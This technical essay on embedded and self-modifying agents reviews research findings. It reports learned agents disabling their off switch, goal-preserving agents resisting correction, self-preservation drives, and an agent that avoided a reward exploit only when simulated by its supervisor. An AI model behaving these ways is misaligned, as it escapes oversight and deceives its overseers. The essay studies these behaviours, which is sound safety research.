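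A robot with correct values will accept quite serious damage in exchange for saving enough time. Suppose the magnet damages the motors but leaves the program intact, so that each later push fails with probability *q*. Using the magnet is then worth 8.1(1 − *q*)/(1 − 0.9*q*), which exceeds 7.29 if *q* is below about 0.53.

Including the rewrite in the transition function also gives the right number, provided the modeller knows what the new program does. In every rewritten state, all three actions must move the ball towards the rim. No policy can then collect anything from 1, so the optimal value is 0. The single off state in the tree example worked the same way.

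Crossed motor wires don't need this treatment. If a command to push left now moves the ball right, a robot that can detect the fault will give the opposite command, so the optimal value of 9 is correct. The ordinary MDP handles damage between the program and the world quite well, but it goes wrong when the program itself is damaged.

### Whisky, gold and the off switch

Some learning algorithms make this mistake in practice. In one of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5. The whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its later moves are random and it may take a long time to reach the coin.

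Q-learning values each state by the best action available in the next one, whatever the agent then does. Such algorithms learn "what is the best policy if it could be followed", and by that standard the whisky adds a reward of 5 without reducing the 50 available at the goal. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones caused by the whisky, and learns to walk around the flask.

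Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the MDP to cover such cases. They added a function *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* occurs in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this is just the probability that π assigns to *a*. They then looked at the equation that Q-learning solves:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

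*P*<sub>A</sub> does not appear in the equation. Any policy that satisfies the equation is therefore optimal for a world in which nothing alters the agent's actions, even if something altered them during training. The maximum over *a*′ causes this error. The repair described above replaces it with the action that actually occurs, which gives the true value of the current policy.

The repair has its own complication, because a policy that is greedy with respect to its own true values may not exist. Langlois and Everitt give an example where none exists because the environment replaces an action only when the policy picks it with certainty, which an ordinary transition function could not do.

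"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" tests four algorithms on a small version of the whisky task and on a task where a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. Two of the algorithms are versions of Sarsa. "Virtual" Sarsa learns from a next action drawn from the agent's policy, while "empirical" Sarsa learns from the next action that actually occurred. A third algorithm, evolution strategies, compares whole policies by their total reward.

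| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

No algorithm behaved well in both the off-switch and whisky environments. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions tolerates the off switch and drinks the whisky, while one that accounts for them avoids both. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get an agent to tolerate the off switch and avoid the whisky by treating the interruption as a change to the action and the whisky as part of the transition function. This coding choice determines whether a trained agent disables its off switch.

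This works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the present state. In another of their environments, a supervisor first simulates the agent's policy and aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3, if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. In the real task, exploiting the flaw earns a reward of 3 and doing the task properly earns 2. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept stopping it. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies learned to avoid the exploit in the simulation and use it in the real task. The supervisor has access to the policy itself, and the most successful policy takes advantage of that access.

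Recent language models do well on the whisky task without training on it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on a text version without explaining the rules. The models' average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, with an approximate maximum of 45. These scores do not show that the models understood what the flask does to them. On the interruption task, for example, one of the same models got a high safety score because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and walked into it.

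### Value functions that leave the agent's goals alone

In the whisky task the agent changes itself by accident. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, before Bostrom, that an intelligent system able to change itself deliberately would protect its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this claim into theorems and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates value.

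In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent selects policies by name, and some policies must be unnamed, because if policies could choose among all policies, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. The agent can make any nameable change at any time.

| Value function | Goal that judges the future | Policy assumed to act in the future | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
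|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the future one | either | promotes it | an agent that cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | indifferent | self-damage |
| Realistic | the present one | the future one | discourages it | resistance to correction |

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that time, so it submits the command and obtains the highest possible value without winning a game. After that, its only goal may be to stay switched on, or it may have no goal.

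The ignorant value function contains the same error as the magnet calculation, because it is computed as if the current policy will keep choosing actions after the agent has replaced it. Everitt and colleagues prove that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to an action whichever policy it installs, so it has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so.

If the agent starts with a policy that is optimal under the repaired value function, called the realistic value function, then every policy it later switches to will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability. A successor policy that would act worse after even one observation therefore has a strictly lower expected value, so the agent does not install it. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy never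 modifies itself, which is also true of ignorant agents.

The theorem allows harmless rewrites, such as faster code with the same behaviour. It also covers only situations the agent reaches, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for histories that never occur.

The central assumption is *modification-independence*, which means that a rewrite "changes nothing except the program", so neither the utility function nor the agent's observations depend on the rewrite itself. The theorem therefore does not apply to the exceptions Bostrom allowed. An agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it affects how they treat it, and one that drops part of a goal to save storage frees memory. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chessboard program to make it report wins, because that changes the agent's observations, not its utility function.

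What counts as self-modification also depends on how the agent is described. A Q-learning agent updates its table of values after every step, but Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a rule that maps whole histories to actions. Under this definition, the agent follows one policy throughout, and its learning is part of that policy rather than self-modification.

Because a realistic agent preserves its initial utility function, it will resist its designers' attempts to correct any mistake in that function. For the same reason, an agent whose utility function is supposed to improve as it learns about human values will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning.

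The theorem also requires a perfect optimizer. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when each choice may fall short of the best one by a small amount ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the most the agent can lose from step *t* onwards is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

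At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this starts at 0.01 and reaches 10, the maximum possible loss, by step 67. This happens because discounting gives the distant future so little weight today that a rewrite that ruins it looks almost harmless. An agent that cannot rewrite itself can choose again when that future arrives, but a rewritten agent may no longer have its old standard for choosing.

Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. If a perfect optimizer has a utility function that is off by at most 0.01 per step, the corresponding loss is 0.2. If its beliefs about the environment are off by a similar margin, the loss is about 1.65. Neither loss grows with time, because such an agent never installs a successor it judges to be worse. Tětek and colleagues calculated worst cases, so an imperfect agent will not necessarily deteriorate over time. But it has no guarantee against doing so, and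 every agent anyone can build is imperfect. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as an open question how far such requirements hold when systems based on language models repeatedly revise their own improvement process.

### When the environment runs the agent

Everitt and colleagues allow only the agent to edit its program. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already dropped that restriction in two stages. Their *space-embedded* agent proposes an action and its own next program, and the environment returns the program that will run, which may be the proposed one or a version altered by rain or an engineer. The program still runs on a separate machine with unlimited computing power.

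For a *space-time-embedded* agent, the environment does the computing too. Write π<sub>*t*</sub> for the contents of the agent's memory at step *t*, and ρ for the probability that the environment produces those contents given everything before. The value of a history is then

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\right],$$

where *u* is the utility and γ<sub>*t*</sub> is the weight on step *t*. The formula contains no actions and no maximum. The only maximum comes before the first step, over all initial programs up to a certain length. An engineer writes a program into the robot's memory, lets go, and the valley does the rest. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the first program exercises genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment as well.

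They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The initial program is a square of cells, some of which form a pattern called the agent's heart. Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, perhaps because the square detects and avoids gliders. Nothing inside the square has to represent the utility function. Once the simulation starts, the boundary between agent and surroundings may blur or disappear, and π<sub>*t*</sub> is then the part of the grid that the utility function evaluates.

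The valuation error cannot occur here, because every later step is what the environment would actually do with that program. But the theory does not specify what the agent should do at step two. It also rules out a universally good learner, because for any reward-seeking agent there is an environment that recognizes its code, always gives it a reward of 0, and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

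The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014) summarizes a difficulty that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found. An agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the world has to reason about reasoners like itself. In one model based on formal logic, naive ways of doing this let the agent put off an important task forever, since each version can rely on a later one to do it. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by ranking programs according to what they achieve, so a program that procrastinates gets a low score. Their approach is sensible for a designer with unlimited computing power, but it doesn't help an agent that has limited time to decide whether to trust its successor.

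Wyeth and Hutter think that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model captures every problem of embeddedness but makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. Their own variant, joint AIXI, stays closer to AIXI and predicts the agent's actions with the same distribution as its observations, so an action becomes evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. One predicts that the robot will push left nine times in ten and that pushing left works, and the other predicts that it will push left one time in ten and that pushing left fails. Ordinary AIXI gives pushing left a 50 percent chance of working, while joint AIXI gives it 90 percent, because the push itself would be evidence for the first hypothesis.

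An adversary can exploit this shifting of weights in the environment that copies the agent's last action. Formally, joint AIXI's distribution does not *dominate* AIXI's, meaning that no positive constant *c* makes joint AIXI's probability at least *c* times AIXI's for every history. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's distribution doesn't dominate the joint one either, in which case each would predict some histories better than the other. It is an open question whether the rescaled version can learn random environments as well as deterministic ones.

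Predicting its own actions does not by itself fix an agent's valuation error. Joint AIXI still plans as if it will take the best action at every later step, whatever its model predicts it will do. Self-AIXI, another variant, comes closer to a fix because it is uncertain about its own policy and looks only one step ahead, so it can value later steps by what it expects to do. Reflective AIXI instead addresses the adversary by expanding its set of hypotheses to include agents like itself. It still needs unlimited computation, and how it would treat recursive self-improvement is unknown.

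*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) also makes the agent part of the environment's state, but keeps its sensor, policy and actuator separate. The sensor turns the state into an observation, the policy turns the observation into an *intention*, and the actuator turns the intention into an action. An agent is *sensitive* to a state that changes any of these three components, so the valley robot is sensitive to fog on its lens, crossed motor wires and the magnet. In a terminal state, all three have stopped working. *Integrity* is the extent to which the agent avoids terminal states, and *vulnerability* is the extent to which its sensitivity threatens its integrity.

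This vocabulary is useful for building simulations, where a designer can blur the sensors as a damage counter rises or weaken the motors as a battery runs down. It also allows for changes that benefit the agent, as growth and learning benefit animals. Christov-Moore and colleagues go further and hold that an embodied agent's fundamental drive is to persist. Sensitivity alone does not imply such a drive. A robot can rust in the rain without tending to seek shelter, so the drive has to come from evolution, training or a designer. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with this drive might resist being shut down or corrected.

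### A flipped bit and a moved ball

Describing the valley as a single dynamical system makes all of this formalism unnecessary, because kicking a ball and flipping a bit both perturb the state *x*.

Flint distinguishes two kinds of perturbation to the robot, either of which may be microscopic. Some, like a cut wire or scrambled code, destroy it. Others, like a flipped sign in a critical calculation, leave it working but change its target.

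| Change to the state | Where the ball goes afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Someone kicks the ball to the rim | to the bottom | none on the target |
| One push in ten starts to fail | to the bottom, a little later | none on the target |
| Someone cuts the power cable | nowhere | destroys the robot |
| The magnet rewrites the program | to the rim | changes the target |

After the cable is cut, the ball stays wherever someone leaves it, so the system no longer optimizes for any position of the ball. After the magnet rewrites the robot, the system still has a large basin and a small target, but the target is in the wrong place. This outcome is worse than the first for anyone who lives on the rim, although optimal value in the fourteen-state MDP is the same for the rewritten robot as for an intact one.

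The second row shows a loss. In an MDP, having the ball at 1 is worth less when pushes fail. The definition of an optimizing system depends only on where the system ends up, so a worn robot and a new one are equally good if both end up in the same place.

The basin-of-attraction definition makes goal-content integrity testable. Suppose the robot stores three copies of its program and, at every step, overwrites any bit that differs from the other two. If a bit flips in one copy, it is corrected at the next step and the ball still goes to the bottom, so the perturbation stays inside the basin. If the same bit flips in two copies, the error spreads to the third and the system may leave the basin. An engineer can map the basin by experiment without deciding what the robot's goal is or where the boundary between the robot and the valley lies.

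But the map does not distinguish error-correcting memory from a robot that locks the engineer out of the workshop, because both restore the old program after an attempt to change it. The memory uses a fixed routine that the engineer can switch off, while the robot may find a new way to stop each new attempt. Telling them apart requires a wider range of perturbations, including some aimed at the defence itself. Flint's second kind of perturbation covers both repair and sabotage, since an engineer who corrects a badly chosen goal does the same thing to *x* as a vandal who spoils a good one. He observes that if people can find changes that bring the target into line with their own goals, they have a way to move between basins.

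If the robot's program rewrites part of itself, that self-modification is an ordinary step from *x* to *f*(*x*) in this description, not a perturbation, because a perturbation comes from outside. A robot might replace all its code every night and never leave the basin. Tětek and colleagues worry that it may be impossible to define self-modification without a boundary between agent and environment. Predicting where the ball will end up doesn't require a definition, because *f* applies to every change in the same way.

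Asking what the robot would choose requires a definition. In the basin description, the update rule determines whether the robot uses the magnet. The description doesn't assign a value of 7.29 to pushing or 0 to using the magnet, so it gives no basis for calling the use of the magnet a mistake. To compare the two, one can start the valley twice, with a different program in memory each time, and add up the original reward along each history. Orseau and Ring's maximum over initial programs extends this comparison to every program. It ranks programs for the engineer who installs one, but it requires a reward function, which the basin description does not supply, and a way to change the program while holding the rest of the valley fixed.

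## Converting one description into the other

Turning an MDP into a dynamical system takes a few routine steps, but the reverse conversion requires choices that the system's update rule does not determine. In an MDP, changing a robot's program while keeping its environment fixed only means choosing another policy.

### From a decision process to a closed system

Fixing the policy removes every choice from an MDP. If the policy picks action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*), the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ is

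$$P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

The result is a *Markov chain*, a system whose present state determines the probabilities of its next state. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes such a chain as an MDP with a single action. If the policy and the transitions are deterministic, the chain is an update rule, *f*(*s*) = *T*(*s*, π(*s*)).

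The state of this chain still doesn't include the program. A magnet that overwrites the robot's memory changes π, which is part of the rule rather than the state. The next step is to add a memory *m* to the state and let *m* determine the action.

Chatterjee and Chmelík (2014), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, write out the standard construction. Their controller has a set of memory states, a rule α that picks an action from the memory, and a rule *u* that updates the memory. The joint state is the pair (*s*, *m*). In each step, the controller picks an action, the world moves to *s*′, and the controller computes its new memory from the old memory, the new observation *o*(*s*′) and the action:

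$$P(s',m'\mid s,m)=\sum_a \alpha(a\mid m)\;T(s'\mid s,a)\;u(m'\mid m,o(s'),a)$$

Because the action depends only on the memory, a robot that reacts to the ball's position has to keep a copy of that position in memory. With full observability, the copy is always correct. The joint system also has states in which the copy is wrong, and tampering with the memory can put the system in one of them.

A controller that sees only part of the world may need a lot of memory. Chatterjee and Chmelík study controllers that must earn an average reward of exactly 1 with certainty. It is not always enough for these controllers to remember which states the world might be in. If any finite-memory controller can earn this reward, then one with at most 2<sup>3|*S*|+|*A*|</sup> memory states can, where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. For five states and three actions, the bound is 262,144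 memory states, which would give the joint system about 1.3 million states.

### When the agent boundary is exact

Now suppose that someone starts with a joint system in which anything may affect anything. If it is deterministic, its update rule has two parts:

$$s'=F(s,m),\qquad m'=G(s,m)$$

The system contains an agent of the kind that decision processes describe if it meets two conditions.

1. The memory changes only by the agent's own update rule applied to its observations. (The rule may also use the agent's own actions.) The ball, the rain and the engineer can then affect the memory only by affecting what the robot observes.
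2. The memory affects the rest of the world only through actions, so that *F*(*s*, *m*) = *T*(*s*, α(*m*)). Two programs that send the same push then have the same effect on the valley.

If both conditions hold, an engineer could replace the robot's controller with any other that has the same inputs and outputs, and *T* would correctly predict how the valley responds. The magnet breaks the first condition. A processor hot enough to melt the ice under the ball breaks the second, because two programs that send the same pushes may produce different amounts of heat.

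Whether the conditions hold depends on how an influence reaches the robot, not on how much it changes the robot. Suppose the robot has a data port, and its program installs any code that arrives there. An engineer who sends new code through the port changes the robot as thoroughly as the magnet does, but the first condition still holds because the code arrives as an observation and the robot's own update rule installs it.

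*«Boundaries», Part 3a* turns both conditions into quantities. The post models the world as one Markov chain and divides its state into the *viscera* (the inside of a living system), a passive boundary for perceptions, an active boundary for actions, and the environment. *Infiltration* is the amount of information that the environment's present state adds about the next viscera and actions, beyond what the present viscera and boundary already provide. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding amount for influences from the viscera to the outside that bypass the boundary. The boundary is perfect when both are zero. A rule that predicts the system's next viscera and action from its present viscera and boundary can be exactly right only if infiltration is zero, and according to the post, every such rule will probably be somewhat wrong about real organisms.

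These quantities are more precise than Flint's duality, the degree to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. They also measure something different, because a robot and a vase are clearly two things even if the vase can fall on the robot's off switch.

### A row of cells with fifteen joint states

A small example shows how breaching the first condition affects a basin. A ball lies in one of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and the robot's memory holds "go left", "go right" or "off", which gives fifteen joint states. At each step the robot moves the ball one cell towards the end named in its memory, and leaves it there once it arrives. If its memory holds "off", the robot does nothing.

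In the second version of the example, cell 2 contains a trap. If the ball is in that cell, the trap switches the robot off before the robot can move the ball. The table lists the cell where the ball ends up.

| Memory at the start | Trap in cell 2? | Ball starts at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go left | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| go right | no | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
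| off | no | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| go left | yes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| go right | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| off | yes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Without the trap, six joint states lead to the ball resting in cell 0: all five with "go left", and the one in which the robot is off and the ball is already there. With the trap, only three do. The target set contains two joint states in both versions, because the ball stays in cell 0 if the memory holds "go left" or "off". So the trap shrinks the basin from three times the size of the target set to one and a half times. Seven joint states now lead to the ball in cell 2 with the robot off, so that outcome has the largest basin in the system.

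An MDP over the cells alone has five states and no memory. For a robot that always pushes left, it predicts that the ball reaches cell 0 from anywhere. If the reward is 1 whenever the ball is in cell 0, and the discount rate is 0.9, the predicted values of cells 2, 3 and 4 are 8.1, 7.29 and about 6.56. The robot actually earns nothing from any of them. These values include reward from pushes that never happen, as do the optimal values of the rewritten robot near the magnet.

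A modeller could repair the five-state MDP by declaring that no push moves a ball out of cell 2. For a robot that starts with "go left", the repaired MDP gives the right final cell in all five cases if nothing disturbs the ball, so these runs can't reveal what is wrong with the repair. But if a passer-by moves the ball from cell 2 to cell 1, the repaired MDP predicts that the robot will push it on to cell 0, when in fact the robot is off and the ball stays in cell 1. The prediction is wrong because the repaired MDP tracks only the ball's position, while the trap has a lasting effect on the memory.

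Rewards on the joint system can also describe a basin. In a finite Markov chain, a *recurrent class* is a set of states that the chain never leaves and in which every state can lead to every other. Chatterjee and Chmelík prove that a starting state earns an average reward of 1 with certainty exactly when every recurrent class it can reach consists of states with reward 1. If the reward is 1 for a ball in cell 0, those starting states are the basin. There are six without the trap and three with it. If the trap works only half the time, a robot with "go left" succeeds from cells 2, 3 and 4 with probability one half. Those states are outside the basin, although they are better than states where success is impossible.

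Infiltration can also be calculated here. Suppose the robot is blind, so its passive boundary is empty, and each of the fifteen joint states is equally likely at the start. The ball's position then adds about 0.48 bits of information about the next memory state. This amount falls over the next two steps and is zero from the fourth step on, by which time every robot the trap will ever catch is off. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* leaves open whether to average the figures for different times or take the largest. Over a long run the average approaches zero, even though the trap determined where the ball ended up in six of the fifteen cases. The largest value is the better guide for a single irreversible event such as a shutdown.

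If the robot has a camera that shows which cell the ball is in, infiltration is zero from the start, because the ball's position is then part of the passive boundary and adds no further information. But the fifteen joint states and the moves between them do not change. "The ball switched the robot off" and "the robot saw the ball in cell 2 and switched itself off" describe the same update rule. The rule alone therefore does not determine whether the boundary is exact. We must first specify what the robot observes and which changes to the memory belong to its own program.

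### Drawing the boundary in a closed system

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* treats the boundary between agent and environment as part of our description of the world, not part of the world itself. Its models require four functions, which specify what the agent observes, how it interprets the observation, how it picks an action, and how the action affects the world. Someone who starts with only the update rule of a closed system has to identify all four functions in that rule to build such a model.

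Where we draw the boundary between agent and environment affects the quantities in power-seeking theorems. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that learn to play video games. Programmers often shrink the screen image before the learning algorithm receives it. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent sees the small image, or as part of the agent, so that it sees the full one. The algorithm does the same thing either way, but the optimal values generally differ, because the best policy for the full image may use details that the small one lacks.

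Jiang's smallest example has one action, which gives a reward of 1 in context A and 0 in context B. The two contexts are equally common. The optimal values are 1 and 0 if the problem is described so that the agent can tell the contexts apart, and there is a single optimal value of 0.5 if it is described so that the agent cannot. Suppose a learning algorithm estimates 0.5 in both contexts. A standard theorem guarantees it a return of at least −0.5 under the first description and at least 0.5 under the second, although the algorithm and its data are the same and it cannot choose a wrong action, since there is only one.

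The optimal policy can change too. In an example adapted from another of Jiang's, a task ends in hidden state A or B, and the agent earns 1 for naming the right one. Working carefully earlier in the task raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent that cannot see the hidden state should work carefully and then name A, which earns 0.9 on average. An agent that can see it always earns 1, so working carelessly is also optimal. A learner who copies the second agent may learn nothing about how to do the task.

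Something close to this can happen in practice. Some planning programs try out moves in a simulated game by saving the computer's memory and restoring it later. The saved memory includes the random number generator, so the game has no chance events for the planner. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate such planners, but the networks receive only the screen image as input, so they cannot predict what the generator will produce.

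The average return of a fixed policy, from the task's usual starting states, does not depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the rewards. The same kind of average can be calculated for a closed system once someone adds a reward function, because each starting state already contains the program that will run. Optimal values need a boundary because they require a maximum over policies. POWER also needs one because it averages optimal values over many reward functions.

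According to Abel and colleagues, agency depends on four choices, and the row of cells needs all of them. The first is the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity. The second is a way to tell whether the system is the source of its own actions, which determines whether the robot or the trap caused the stop in cell 2. Abel and colleagues cite work on causal models in which the answer depends on which variables the model contains. The third is a test of whether the system meaningfully pursues a goal, which is needed because a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. The fourth is a standard for adaptation. A robot that pushes left from cell 3 and right from cell 1 adapts if any change of output counts, but not if we regard it as following a single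 unchanging rule.

The system constrains these choices, so Abel and colleagues' description of them as arbitrary is too strong if it means unconstrained. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) define an agent as a system together with an interpretation that assigns to each of the system's states a belief about a hidden world. These beliefs must change as Bayes' theorem requires, and the system's actions must be optimal given its beliefs.

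The blind robot with "go left" in its memory shows how restrictive this is. Suppose someone interprets that memory state as the belief that the ball is in cell 3. After one push, a Bayesian would believe that the ball is in cell 2. But the memory still holds "go left", so the interpretation still assigns the robot the belief that the ball is in cell 3, and it fails. In the row without a trap, the only belief that a push to the left doesn't change is certainty that the ball is already in cell 0. The robot can count as an agent that wants the ball in cell 0, but only if it is also certain that the ball is already there. A robot would need a more informative memory to be interpreted as having more sensible beliefs.

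### An automaton inside its world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the closed system and proves when part of it is an agent. The world is a grid or similar structure that can simulate any computation, and each cell's next value depends on a few nearby cells. An *embedded automaton* has input cells, output cells and internal-state cells, plus a rule that produces the output and a rule that updates the internal state. These correspond, in order, to the observations, actions, parameters, policy and learning rule in reinforcement learning.

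The theorem requires the input cells to be exactly the cells outside the automaton's internal state that can influence that state during one of its steps. This requirement is the first of the two conditions above, in a form that can be checked by looking at the grid. When it holds, the automaton behaves like a policy with memory acting in a partially observable decision process.

The condition becomes harder to meet when the automaton is slow. In the Game of Life, a cell's next value depends on the cell and its eight neighbours. The number of surrounding cells that can influence a ten-by-ten block is 44 within one step, 96 within two steps, and 800 within ten. Simulating one step of an automaton may take many steps of the world, so an exact boundary may require the automaton to take a wide surrounding area as input, unless something shields it.

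The theorem has no counterpart to the second condition. In the proof, the state of the decision process is the state of the whole world, including the automaton, so an internal cell that disturbs its neighbours without using the output cells does not violate any assumption. But including the automaton also means that the state already fixes what the automaton will output. Working out what would follow from a different output requires overwriting the output cells and leaving the rest alone, which the world's own rule does not do.

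Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton's finite internal state rules out some sequences of inputs and outputs. For example, if its input stays constant, an automaton with four internal states must return to an earlier state within four steps, so its actions cannot repeat with a period longer than four.

A limit on which policies the robot's memory can hold matters for the power-seeking theorems because an optimal policy is the best of *all* policies. With five cells and three actions, there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 policies that assign an action to each cell. The robot's memory in the fifteen-state example can hold three programs. It would need at least eight bits to be able to hold any one of the 243. In a world with more states than the robot has memory cells, most policies do not fit inside the robot, but a maximum over all policies still includes them.

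### One action in each joint state

A robot with "go left" in its memory and the ball in cell 3 pushes left. The fifteen-state system specifies the result of this push, but not what would have happened if the robot had pushed right instead. The system does include the state "ball in cell 3, memory holds 'go right'", but that is a different starting point, from which the robot will keep pushing right.

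The closed system's description leaves out the choices that POWER depends on. If POWER is applied to it directly, the maximum over policies has only one candidate, because each joint state leads to a single future. If the reward of each cell is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, every future has an average reward of 1/2 per step. All fifteen joint states then have a POWER of 1/2 at every discount rate, the same as being shut down. Adding the trap leaves these values unchanged, although it stops the robot in six of the ten states where it starts out switched on.

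To get any other answer, someone must decide what could have been different. The table gives four possibilities for the case where the ball is in cell 2, the memory holds "go left", and there is no trap. POWER is the limit as the discount rate approaches 1.

| What the modeller allows to vary | Where the ball can end up | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | cell 0 | 1/2 |
| the next push | cell 0 | 1/2 |
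| the program, once, at the start | cell 0, 2 or 4 | 3/4 |
| every push | any cell | 5/6 |

If only the next push varies, the robot follows its old program afterwards and brings the ball back to cell 0. Orseau and Ring vary the program at the start when they rank programs for an engineer. The ordinary MDP lets every push vary, so it has the largest set of options and the highest POWER. All four choices are valid, but for different questions, which concern an observer, a glitch in a motor, an engineer and an agent outside the world, respectively.

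The trap reduces the last two figures to 1/2 if a robot that is off has no pushes to vary. A modeller who lets the agent keep pushing after its memory is set to "off" would still get 5/6. Converting a closed system into an MDP therefore requires a list of actions for each joint state, including states where the robot is damaged or off, and the update rule does not supply this list.

### Taking the five-dollar bill

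An engineer can supply the missing alternatives by swapping programs, but a robot that reasons about its own choice has to supply them from inside the system. Emmy's choice between the two bills, known as the *five-and-ten problem*, shows why this is difficult. If she is certain not to take one of the bills, taking it has probability zero, so conditioning on that action means dividing by zero. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) adds that conditioning on actions first requires a list of possible actions and a formal statement of what it means for the agent to take each one.

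An agent might try to use logical proof instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own code and the code of a simple universe, which pays out whichever bill it takes. The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

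The program takes the five if it searches for long enough. The reason is the sentence *P*: "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose that *P* has a proof. The program will find it and take the five.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The program does not take the ten. A statement of the form "if *A*, then *B*" is true in ordinary logic whenever *A* is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
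4. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true, and the program can prove this much about itself.
5. *Löb's theorem* says that if a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can prove *P*.

The program therefore finds a proof of *P* and takes the five. It rejects the ten because of a claim that is true only because it rejects the ten. More computing time doesn't help, since the proof contains no error. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs about both bills takes the ten in this simple universe. But if the universe is harder to predict and has the same payoffs, the shortest proof may again lead the agent to take the five.

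Another approach is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) assumes that anyone reasoning about a decision gives every possible option a probability above zero. The assumption is realistic because a machine may change a little between being inspected and making its decision. Giving every option a positive probability removes the division by zero but does not guarantee sensible answers.

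Conditioning on an action can mislead, as the row of cells without a trap shows. The ball is in cell 2 and the robot's memory almost certainly holds "go left". Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that something has changed the memory to "go right", and a separate one in a thousand that the motor will reverse the next push. If the robot conditions on pushing right, the two explanations are equally likely. If the memory has changed, the ball will end up in cell 4, and if the motor reversed the push, the robot will bring the ball back to cell 0. So the robot concludes that pushing right leads to each end with probability one half. This figure depends on the relative frequency of the two faults, so the robot can't use it to judge whether pushing right is a good choice. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which an agent always takes the left path because it would go right only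 if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

Researchers disagree about whether such correlations belong in a decision. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls them spurious when they reflect what could have caused the action rather than what the action would bring about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends some of them. Its agents treat their own action as evidence and choose the one that leads them to expect the best outcome. If two copies of such an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, one copy's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will too, so both cooperate. Agents that consider only the causal effects of their own action defect. Both sides of the dispute can accept the same joint probabilities of actions and outcomes and still disagree about which alternatives to compare.

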